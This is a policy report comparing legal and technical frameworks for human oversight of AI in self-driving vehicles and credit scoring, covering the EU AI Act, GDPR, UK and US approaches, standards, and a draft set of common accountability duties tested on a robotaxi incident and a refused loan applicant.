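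A country that allows such tests must require a testing plan agreed with the authorities. It must also apply most of the conditions that the Act sets for testing other high-risk systems, including oversight by qualified people with the necessary training and authority. But Article 60a leaves out the condition that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The amendment does not explain the omission, but a likely reason is that nobody can undo a vehicle's turn into oncoming traffic the way a bank can cancel a loan refusal it made during a test.

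### Which lending software the Act covers

Credit models fall under the Act in full, but not everything a lender automates is a credit model. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, includes systems that score people for consumer loans or mortgages. It excludes the following, provided that they don't also assess creditworthiness:

- software that chooses marketing offers or helps applicants fill in a form
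- software that only values the house or car securing a loan
- software that watches for signs of default after the bank has lent the money
- software that handles complaints about refusals

The last exclusion can leave a gap in human oversight. Suppose a bank's complaint-sorting AI wrongly marks the letter about the paid phone bill as a general complaint. The applicant may never reach the reviewer who could correct her score. This part of the Act would not require anyone to oversee the software, because it has not assessed her creditworthiness. She would still have a right to a review under the Consumer Credit Directive, but she would have to know to insist on it.

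The Commission also gives the example of a credit agency that runs a scoring system and passes the scores to lenders. It treats the agency as the deployer and says the deployer need not be the firm that uses the score. This makes it fairly clear that the agency must assign people to oversee the system, but it does not settle whether a bank that receives only the score must do so too.

These examples are guidance, and a court could read the Act differently. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the Commission's consultation draft of guidelines on the same category.

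### Later dates and a gap for existing models

The 2026 amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for Annex III uses, including credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The law firm Cooley attributes the Annex III delay mainly to late technical standards. The Commission had proposed that the rules start when standards became available, but the final text sets fixed dates, so the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready.

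A credit model already in use when the rules start will be exempt until its design changes significantly. If one bank launches a model on 15 November 2027 and a competitor launches a similar one on 15 December, the competitor must comply with the Act at once, but the first bank could use its model for years without meeting the Act's human oversight requirements.

The exemption spares firms from rebuilding systems they introduced lawfully. But a credit model becomes less accurate as the economy and borrowers change, and a bank that fears losing the exemption might put off improving its model. This risk depends largely on whether retraining a model on recent loans counts as a significant change. In the meantime, data protection and consumer credit law apply to both banks.

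### Machinery follows vehicles

The amendment moved machinery, including industrial robots, from section A of Annex I to section B, alongside other products governed mainly by sector law, because its makers would otherwise have had to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. Makers of AI-enabled machinery will mainly follow the EU's Machinery Regulation.

Lawmakers gave the Commission firmer instructions for machinery than for vehicles. The Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028 and also reflect the Act's provisions on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The vehicle provisions have no such deadline or list. A factory robot could therefore be subject to an equivalent of Article 14 before a robotaxi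 is.

Other products may also be exempted from some of the AI Act's requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where the product laws in section A of Annex I already protect people at least as well as the Act, so that makers need not meet the same requirement twice. Credit scoring is not in Annex I, so this mechanism does not cover it, but banks have their own partial exemptions for duties that financial law already imposes.

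The Act does not give the two sectors a common supervisor either. The amendment put the Commission's AI Office in charge of many systems built on general-purpose models, such as large language models, if the same company makes the model and the system. But it excluded systems related to the products in Annex I and those of financial institutions that financial authorities already supervise. A carmaker and a bank that each built a system on its own general-purpose model would therefore still answer to different authorities.

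### Data protection law reaches decisions about people

The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so a European bank must comply with both. The GDPR is broader in that it applies to personal data in any industry. But Article 22, its rule on automated decisions, covers only decisions about a person, such as a loan refusal.

A car's decision to brake or swerve does not fit that description well, even though it can affect someone far more seriously. The car usually detects a pedestrian as a moving object and does not evaluate her as an individual. Even if a court applied Article 22, a human review would come too late to help her.

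In vehicles, the GDPR also governs recordings from the camera that watches the driver, and the street images that remote assistants see if people in them are identifiable. Article 22 might apply if a robotaxi company's software automatically banned a passenger who depends on the service to get to work. In lending, Article 22 does not protect a limited company that is refused credit, because a company has no personal data of its own.

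### A treaty that leaves the details to governments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The EU, Britain and the United States have signed it. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

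Article 8 requires governments to ensure adequate oversight "tailored to the specific contexts and risks". This wording can cover both a robotaxi and a credit model because it does not specify who must supervise, when, or with what powers. A government could probably comply by pointing to its existing traffic and credit laws.

The convention is also weaker for private firms. Its obligations cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, including most banks and robotaxi companies, each government may either apply the same obligations or address the risks in another way that serves the treaty's purpose. The convention's rules on remedies suit lending better than driving, since they call for giving people enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or substantially influenced.

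### Britain's shared principles

Britain has relied on common principles instead of a general AI statute. A 2023 government white paper set out five: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators apply them within their own fields. The accountability principle calls for effective oversight and clear lines of responsibility, though human oversight is not a separate principle.

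The same principle can lead to quite different rules. Redress means a human review and perhaps a corrected score for a refused borrower, but a payment from the car's insurer for an injured cyclist. Each remedy suits the harm, and a single rule on redress might have served either the borrower or the cyclist badly.

The principles are weak because the white paper did not turn them into legal rights. If British courts do not follow *SCHUFA*, the transparency principle would still support explaining a credit bureau's score to an applicant, but she couldn't sue the bureau for ignoring the principle. A regulator or Parliament would have to make it enforceable, and the principles set no deadline for doing so.

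### Washington and the states

The United States has no general federal law on overseeing AI, and the federal government has tried to stop states from writing their own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and six months later states were increasingly regulating AI, according to the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

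Members of Congress have since drafted further proposals. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would override state laws related to AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Neither proposal was law at the time. Unless Congress passes such a bill, state laws remain in force until a court blocks them or the state repeals them.

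The House plan's effect on human oversight would depend heavily on the word "development". The plan might not affect state rules on how lenders review refusals or how many hours remote drivers work, because these rules concern how a system is used. California's safety case would be harder to classify, since it covers both the driving system and the remote staff.

The administration has also acted outside Congress. In August 2026, the Justice Department backed a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). A similar challenge could target a state's rules on self-driving vehicles or automated lending.

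*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado had already repealed that law, the 2024 statute that promised refused borrowers an appeal. Older state laws may last longer, because a federal law aimed at AI statutes would not necessarily stop a state from enforcing its general laws against discrimination or unfair business practices when a lender uses a model.

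### General criteria, and the time they assume

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out the four conditions for effective oversight listed at the start of this report: a way to intervene, enough information, freedom to override the system and the intention to do the job properly. They apply to drivers as well as underwriters. The paper is not binding, and the EDPS says that it offers no legal interpretation.

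The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, which assumes that a person has time to step in between a decision and its effect. A bank can create that time by holding refusals for a day, while a carmaker cannot delay a swerve but can design the car to recognise trouble earlier. The EDPS accepts that people need enough time to react and that systems need safeguards to stop them operating beyond their abilities. When there is no time, its criteria can show that human oversight will not work, but they don't set a standard for how safe the car must then be on its own.

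The paper also assumes that the firm will give the supervisor the information needed to judge the output. For a remote assistant, that might be a clear, current picture of a school bus. But no document can tell an underwriter whether an applicant will lose her job next year. The EDPS recommends models that people can understand in such cases, but warns that simple explanations can make reviewers trust a wrong answer more.

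It also suggests having two people judge the same case. Either one checks the other's decision, which takes longer, or both decide at the same time without seeing each other's answer. The first method suits a loan, and the second would suit a question from a stationary robotaxi. The second would need twice as many assistants, though, and they would be hardest to find during a power cut.

The paper is more cautious about checking only a sample of decisions, because reviewers may find the harm after it has happened and people outside the sample get no direct benefit. This criticism is fair if sampling is the only safeguard, but less persuasive if the bank uses the sample to find a fault in the model and reopens every refusal it affected.

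### What the standards ask for

Technical standards could turn such criteria into tests, but most general standards describe how to run an organisation. In 2023 the US standards agency NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. Organisations that follow it define and document their oversight processes, and give someone responsibility for switching off a system that performs outside its intended use. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for managing AI, such as assigning roles and assessing effects on people. Independent auditors can certify that a firm meets it.

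A bank and a robotaxi company could both hold that certificate. It would show that each had a process for choosing and training its supervisors, but not that the bank's underwriters notice wrong entries or that the robotaxi company's remote assistants recognise a school bus.

ISO and its partner IEC have also been working on guidance for human oversight, numbered 42105. Their 2024 specification on controllability, ISO/IEC TS 8200, is more concrete. It covers how people observe a system's state and how control passes between the system and a person. Such a transfer could be a driver taking the wheel, or underwriters taking over when a bank switches off its model.

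The European standard would carry more legal weight. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If the Commission accepts a standard of this kind and publishes its reference, a provider that follows it can presume that it meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. The provider of a credit model would benefit directly, but a carmaker would not, because those requirements do not apply directly to its vehicles.

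The 2026 amendment may narrow this gap. It directs the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I, so that companies can follow one set for both (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Annex I includes the vehicle laws, though vehicle approval depends heavily on UN regulations. It does not include banking law, so the joint standards would not create a common test for cars and loans.

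### Which parts can be tested in both

Some of the general requirements are specific enough to test in a vehicle and in a lending model. None of these standards needs to prescribe the same method for both:

| Requirement | Test in a vehicle | Test in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can stop the system | Order a stop at several speeds and time how long the car takes to reach a safe place | Switch off the model and count the decisions it still sends out |
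| Someone can override the output | Steer against the system and check that it yields | Reverse a trial refusal and check that the applicant's notice changes |
| Records show who intervened and when | Reconstruct a transition demand from the car's data | Reconstruct an underwriter's override from the file |
| The supervisor notices mistakes | Put errors into a simulator drive or into recorded scenes for remote assistants | Put files with known mistakes into the underwriter's queue |

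Other requirements are too vague to test in this way. An inspector can check that a supervisor attended a course on automation bias, but not whether they remain "aware" of it while working. "Adequate" competence and proper intentions are hard to check for the same reason. The best evidence that a supervisor meets these requirements is how well they perform in the last test in the table.

Airport security already uses that test. The EDPS describes software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert and measures their performance.

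A standard that adopted this method would have to set a pass mark and a minimum number of planted mistakes. If the pass mark were 90 per cent and the test had 20 mistakes, a supervisor who normally catches 80 per cent would pass about one time in five. With 200 mistakes, that person would almost never pass. A remote assistant who spends 30 seconds on each scene could judge 200 scenes in 100 minutes. An underwriter who spends eight minutes on each file would need about 27 hours for 200 files, so a small lender might have to spread the test over several months.

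## Could one accountability framework cover both sectors?

A regulator could test remote assistants and underwriters in similar ways, by planting mistakes and counting how many they catch. It is less clear that lawmakers could give both groups' employers the same duties. A shared framework would have to determine who explains a failure of supervision, to whom and with what consequences, both when a car passes a school bus and when a bank refuses a loan.

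Lawmakers could write one statute that imposes the same duties in every sector. They could instead agree on a common core of duties and leave the details to sector rules, or adopt shared principles and let existing regulators decide what to require.

### One statute with the same duties everywhere

The best argument for a single statute is that separate regimes leave gaps. Suppose a carmaker's lending arm finances a self-driving car, and the lender's software orders the car to drive itself back to the dealer after the borrower misses two payments. The vehicle authority checks that the car drives safely, and the financial regulator supervises the loan, but perhaps neither has a rule on whether a person must approve the repossession. The AI Act's duties for credit models would not normally apply either, because the software only checks for missed payments. If the lender had failed to record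 a payment, the borrower could lose the car she needs for work before anyone looked at her file.

The carmaker in this example employs both remote assistants and underwriters, so it would also save effort by having both groups work under the same rules. It might even use one general-purpose model to describe street scenes to the assistants and summarise bank statements for the underwriters. If the model sometimes drops the word "not", it will mislead both groups, but a financial supervisor who discovers the fault has no obvious reason to warn the vehicle authority. Supporters of a single statute can also argue, on grounds of equal protection, that a person harmed by careless supervision should not have fewer rights because of the industry involved.

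*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the EU. The EU and South Korea come closest to having a single framework for both sectors, since each has a comprehensive AI statute. But the EU exempts self-driving vehicles from most of its AI Act.

The main objection to a single framework is that people reasonably want different supervision for different machines. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* points out that many societies accept unsupervised traffic lights, but a person would almost certainly monitor an anaesthetic during surgery. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that lawmakers should write new rules for specific sectors, because the risks and the reasons behind existing rules differ between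 sectors. The supervisors also need different abilities. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) suggests that overseeing a vehicle may require long periods of vigilance, while overseeing credit scores may require training in moral reasoning.

Defenders can reply that a statute need not treat everyone identically. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. However, such general wording is hard to enforce. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a firm could defend whatever it did as the best available. Small businesses might instead avoid AI because they can't tell what the law requires. But a statute with precise time limits would suit one sector at most.

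General-purpose models also give less support for a single framework than they appear to. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends regulating a system according to its use and the chain of events that could lead to harm, rather than its technical type. A model that omits the word "not" creates different dangers in a control room and a bank. Both regulators need to know about the fault, but they could share that information without imposing identical duties.

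### Shared principles only

Regulators who work from shared principles, as Britain's do, can use what they know about their sector and revise their guidance quickly. Prabhakar and colleagues also describe extensive use of guidance in Singapore and Japan. Singapore issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026, and Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance, requests for information and publicity instead of penalties for companies. They note that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute does.

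A firm can ignore such guidance without penalty, and the people it harms cannot enforce the guidance themselves. Supporters reply that regulators can act under their existing powers when a firm falls short. This is persuasive for a robotaxi company, which needs a permit and whose failures block the street. It is less so for a lender whose wrongful refusals stay hidden. It also does not help a borrower whose car drives itself away if no regulator has clear power over the recall.

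### A common core with sector rules

A common core would give everyone the same minimum protection and let specialists set the time limits and pass marks. This approach fits the advice of Crootof and colleagues, who urge lawmakers in any field to clarify the human's role, consider the context, and regulate the person and machine as one system.

Gaube and colleagues have tried something similar on paper, using a single template to describe human oversight in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Its questions cover who monitors the system, what information they receive, how they assess a risk and what they can do about it. In the hiring example, the researchers found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The same questions were useful in all four fields, although the answers depended on local rules, technology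 and working culture. However, the researchers filled in the template themselves, so the exercise does not show how well an ordinary firm could complete it.

The weakness of a common core is that sector regulators may never write the details. The European Commission, for example, has no deadline for taking the AI Act's requirements into account in vehicle rules. Lawmakers could set a deadline and a default rule that applies until the regulator writes a better one. A default for lending might require lenders to give every reviewer enough time to read the whole file. Some defaults would fit the industry badly, but that would give it a reason to help finish the rules.

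Governments have not settled on one approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions governed general-purpose AI partly through existing sector regimes, while the other ten relied only on AI-specific instruments.

### Making the organisation prove that its checks work

Any of these frameworks must specify what a firm has to prove. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and classed only seven as requiring meaningful human input. The others restricted fully automated decisions or stressed that people kept their discretion. Crootof and colleagues took their figure of more than forty American policies from this survey, but most of the documents come from other countries.

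According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. Green also concludes that the promise of human oversight makes poor algorithms look acceptable and lets the people who chose the system blame those who operate it. After a faulty facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed a bad investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time.

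Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight", in which a government agency must justify an algorithm before using it. The agency first asks whether the use is acceptable, how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, software can handle most of the decision-making. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In cases between these two, people should decide unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

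The agency must then show that its human checks work. Researchers would begin with quick experiments on members of the public, repeat the promising ones with the professionals who will do the job, and keep monitoring after launch. Without this evidence, everyone should assume the oversight is ineffective. The agency would then publish its case and seek democratic approval. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, city departments need the council's approval before they can use surveillance technology.

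The burden of proof would transfer well to private firms. A robotaxi company already has to describe its remote operations in its safety case in California, and it could add test results for its staff. A lender could submit similar evidence before launching a credit model. Democratic approval would transfer less easily. A city council has a good claim to decide who uses its streets, but it would be odd for councillors to vote on each bank's cut-off score. A financial supervisor could review the evidence instead, though the public would then have less influence.

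Testing could be too expensive for a small lender. A vendor could run the early experiments for all its customers, but each lender would still have to test its own staff, because results from one workplace may not hold in another. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers and neglecting the context in which people come to rely too heavily on AI. For example, underwriters with a target of 200 reviews an hour may trust the score blindly despite the vendor's warnings, and only the lender can remove that target.

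The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that the law should require a demonstrated ability to override a system, not just the presence of a reviewer. It adds that professionals need regular practice without AI, just as pilots need to practice flying without autopilot. Underwriters could get this practice by judging some files before they see the score.

### Meaningful human control

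Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) approach the problem through moral philosophy in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, taking the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons. They argue that a person can be in the loop without having such control, for instance if the job is only to press a button when a light goes on. They also argue that a system can be under meaningful human control even when nobody approves its individual actions. They set two conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

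Tracking means that the system, including the people who work within it, responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The philosophers' example is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It worked well on its test photographs, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It was responding to the wrong feature and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

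In the Austin case, the reason for waiting was that children might cross the road. The car responded to that reason when it stopped, but no longer did so after the remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. One mistake does not prove that the whole system fails the tracking condition, because the philosophers require sufficient responsiveness without saying how much is enough. The tracing condition was not met if nobody at the company both understood that the car had little means of checking the assistant's answer and felt responsible for that weakness. The assistant presumably knew that a wrong answer could bring blame, but may not have known about the weakness. The engineers knew how the car used the answer, but may have assumed that the assistants would be right.

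The decision on the applicant with the phone bill should depend on whether she is likely to repay, but her score responded to a wrong entry, which was as poor a guide as the snow in the photographs. A loan officer who can correct the entry can bring the decision back in line with her likelihood of repaying. The officer need not understand the whole model, because tracing requires only one suitable person, who could be the head of lending. But if the credit bureau keeps its formula secret, perhaps nobody at the bank understands the score and nobody at the bureau feels responsible for the refusal.

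The two conditions work in both sectors and help locate the failure, but they are less useful for deciding whether a firm has broken the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. A lender whose managers knowingly designed a model to avoid poor districts could satisfy both conditions. Lawmakers would still have to say which reasons the system must respond to.

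Measurement is also difficult. *Meaningful human control* (2021) observed that nobody had yet specified general properties that designers could use to meet the two conditions in different settings. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of drivers' behaviour in a simulator study with their own accounts of how much control they had. According to *CARE Drive* (2026), driving systems built as a single large model do not reveal intermediate steps that researchers could compare with human reasons.

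An inspector could still test such a system from the outside by changing one relevant fact. A robotaxi company could show its staff and software the same street twice, once with a school bus's lights flashing and once with them off. A bank could process the same application twice, once with a phone bill marked as paid and once with it marked as unpaid. If the result does not change when it should, the system is not responding to that fact.

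### Planning for unreliable supervisors

The legal scholar Johann Laux, who co-wrote the test for who is in the loop, assumes that supervisors may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Democracies build distrust of officials into their institutions through courts, limited terms and divided powers. Laux applies the same idea to people who oversee AI, mainly in the public sector.

He sets out six principles. Organisations should justify how they use and oversee AI, rotate their auditors, have groups take some decisions, limit the power of each overseeing body, let people appeal or sue, and publish how oversight works. Some of these conflict. Rotation can reduce an auditor's temptation to go easy on a client in order to be rehired, but an auditor who moves on after two years may never learn how the client's model works.

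Group decisions show how one principle can require different rules in different sectors. Suppose each remote assistant judges a school bus correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The company could rely on one assistant, require two to agree before the car passes, or follow the majority of three:

| Rule | Chance of passing a bus with active signals | Chance of waiting for a bus without them |
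|---|---|---|
| One assistant decides | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two must agree to pass | 1% | 19% |
| The majority of three decides | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring two supervisors to agree before a vehicle proceeds is the safest rule near children, and a needless wait does little harm. A bank that gave each of two reviewers a veto over loans would make fewer bad loans but refuse more good borrowers. Letting three reviewers decide by majority would be fairer to applicants, but it would take three times the work of a single review. In both sectors, extra reviewers would help less than if their mistakes were independent, because people who look at the same blurred image or incomplete file tend to make the same mistake.

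Laux supports Green's demand for evidence but points out a limit. Researchers can measure whether supervisors help a safety system because most people agree that it should prevent deaths and injuries, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair. Langer and colleagues similarly note that no system can satisfy all of the several definitions of fairness at once. A test of underwriters can therefore measure precisely how well they meet a standard that many applicants would reject.

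Software that acts in many steps is another difficulty for both sectors. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that AI agents need more than a human in the loop. It discusses auditing agents afterwards, monitoring them in real time and steering them as they work, and it gives separate recommendations to those who build agents and those who deploy them. A bank whose agent collects documents, contacts an employer and drafts a refusal would need to decide when a person should step in, because someone who checks only the final letter could miss an earlier mistake.

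### A draft core, tested on two cases

The six duties below combine these ideas. They are illustrative, and no legislature has adopted them. The last column shows how well the same wording would fit both the Austin incident and the refused applicant.

| Duty | Draft wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible organisation | One named organisation answers for the outcome, whoever supplied the software or employs the supervisors | Same demand |
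| Purpose | It states what each person in the process is there to achieve | Needs a sector rule |
| Power and time | Each person has the power and time which that purpose requires | Needs a sector rule; no answer when nobody could act in time |
| Evidence | It shows by testing that people in each role achieve their purpose | Same demand for factual mistakes; sector rule for the pass mark; no answer on fairness |
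| Records | It records what each person saw and decided, and when | Same demand |
| Complaints | Anyone affected can complain to someone able to correct the outcome or the practice | Needs a sector rule; no answer for people who do not know they were affected |

In Austin, Waymo would be responsible, as it developed the driving system and ran the service. The bank would be responsible to the applicant because it refused the loan. She would not have to work out whether the mistake lay in the bureau's data or the bank's cut-off. The bank would have to get the entry corrected and could then pursue the bureau, much as British insurers do after paying a crash victim.

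Stating a purpose would have forced Waymo to decide whether the assistant was there to establish a fact, catch the car's mistakes or keep traffic moving. An assistant who is there to catch mistakes must be freer to take time than one the company judges by speed. A bank would also have to choose between a reviewer who corrects refusals and one who only explains them. But a bank could comply with the draft by stating that its reviewer "confirms that the file is complete". A sector rule would therefore have to set a minimum purpose, such as finding and correcting mistakes that could change the decision.

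The same wording about power and time leads to nearly opposite rules in the two sectors. The Austin assistant had enough power to send the car past the bus, and a vehicle rule might reduce that power. The loan applicant needs a reviewer with more power than the employee who confirms refusals, one who can correct her data and reopen the decision. The self-driving car was standing safely, so the assistant could have taken another half-minute. A loan reviewer might need half an hour, and the applicant needs an answer before someone else buys the car she wants. The draft has no rule for emergency braking, where nobody has time to intervene.

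A common duty could make the biggest difference to the evidence of oversight. An auditor with a checklist might find nothing wrong in either case. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), for instance, lists a check that an operator can take control of the system at any time. An employee who confirms 200 refusals an hour could pass that check if the software has a button to stop a refusal. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the results are unclear. An experiment with planted mistakes would suit both firms, because it is a matter of fact whether a bus's signals are on or a bill has been paid.

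Each sector needs its own rule for the pass mark because the same error rate can mean very different harm. If supervisors get 1 per cent of 10,000 cases wrong, that could mean 100 cars driving past children or 100 applicants with an uncorrected score. The regulator would also have to decide how often to repeat the test, since new software or new staff could make an old result meaningless. No test can settle whether it is fair to refuse someone whose record worsened during a long illness, and the draft does not settle it either.

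Records of what the person saw and how long they took would help both investigations. In Austin, the image on the assistant's screen and the response time would help show whether the assistant misread the image or rushed the answer. In the bank, a record that an employee spent 18 seconds on the file and never opened the bureau's data would be strong evidence that the review was not meaningful. Sector rules might still limit how long firms can keep such material, particularly video of children.

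The applicant can easily use a complaints route, because she knows that the bank refused her and wants it to reconsider. In Austin, there was no decision to reverse once the car had passed the school bus. A parent or the bus driver could complain, but the useful response would be for the company to change how its cars handle school buses. A vehicle rule would have to specify who may complain and when the company must report back. The draft helps applicants who never learn of a mistake only if the bank or the regulator looks for such mistakes itself.

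The draft should also affect how an authority treats the supervisors. Green argues that operators should not be immune, but that their responsibility should depend on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job. If Waymo's tests had shown that assistants often misjudged school buses, most of the blame would belong to the managers who kept asking them to make that judgment. If assistants almost always answered correctly and the one involved was watching television, that assistant would deserve more of the blame.

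These results favour a common core supplemented by sector rules, rather than identical duties, since only two of the six items work in both cases without further detail. Principles alone also seem insufficient, because a bank could endorse accountability and still keep its 18-second reviews. The existing regulators could enforce the core in their own sectors if they were also required to tell one another about faults in models that both sectors use.

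Lawmakers would still need to name an authority for cases that involve both sectors, such as a car that drives itself back to the dealer when the borrower appears to have missed a payment. If the financial regulator took charge of such cases, the lender would have to specify what the person approving each repossession must check. That person would need time to look for an unrecorded payment, and the borrower would need a way to object before the car leaves.
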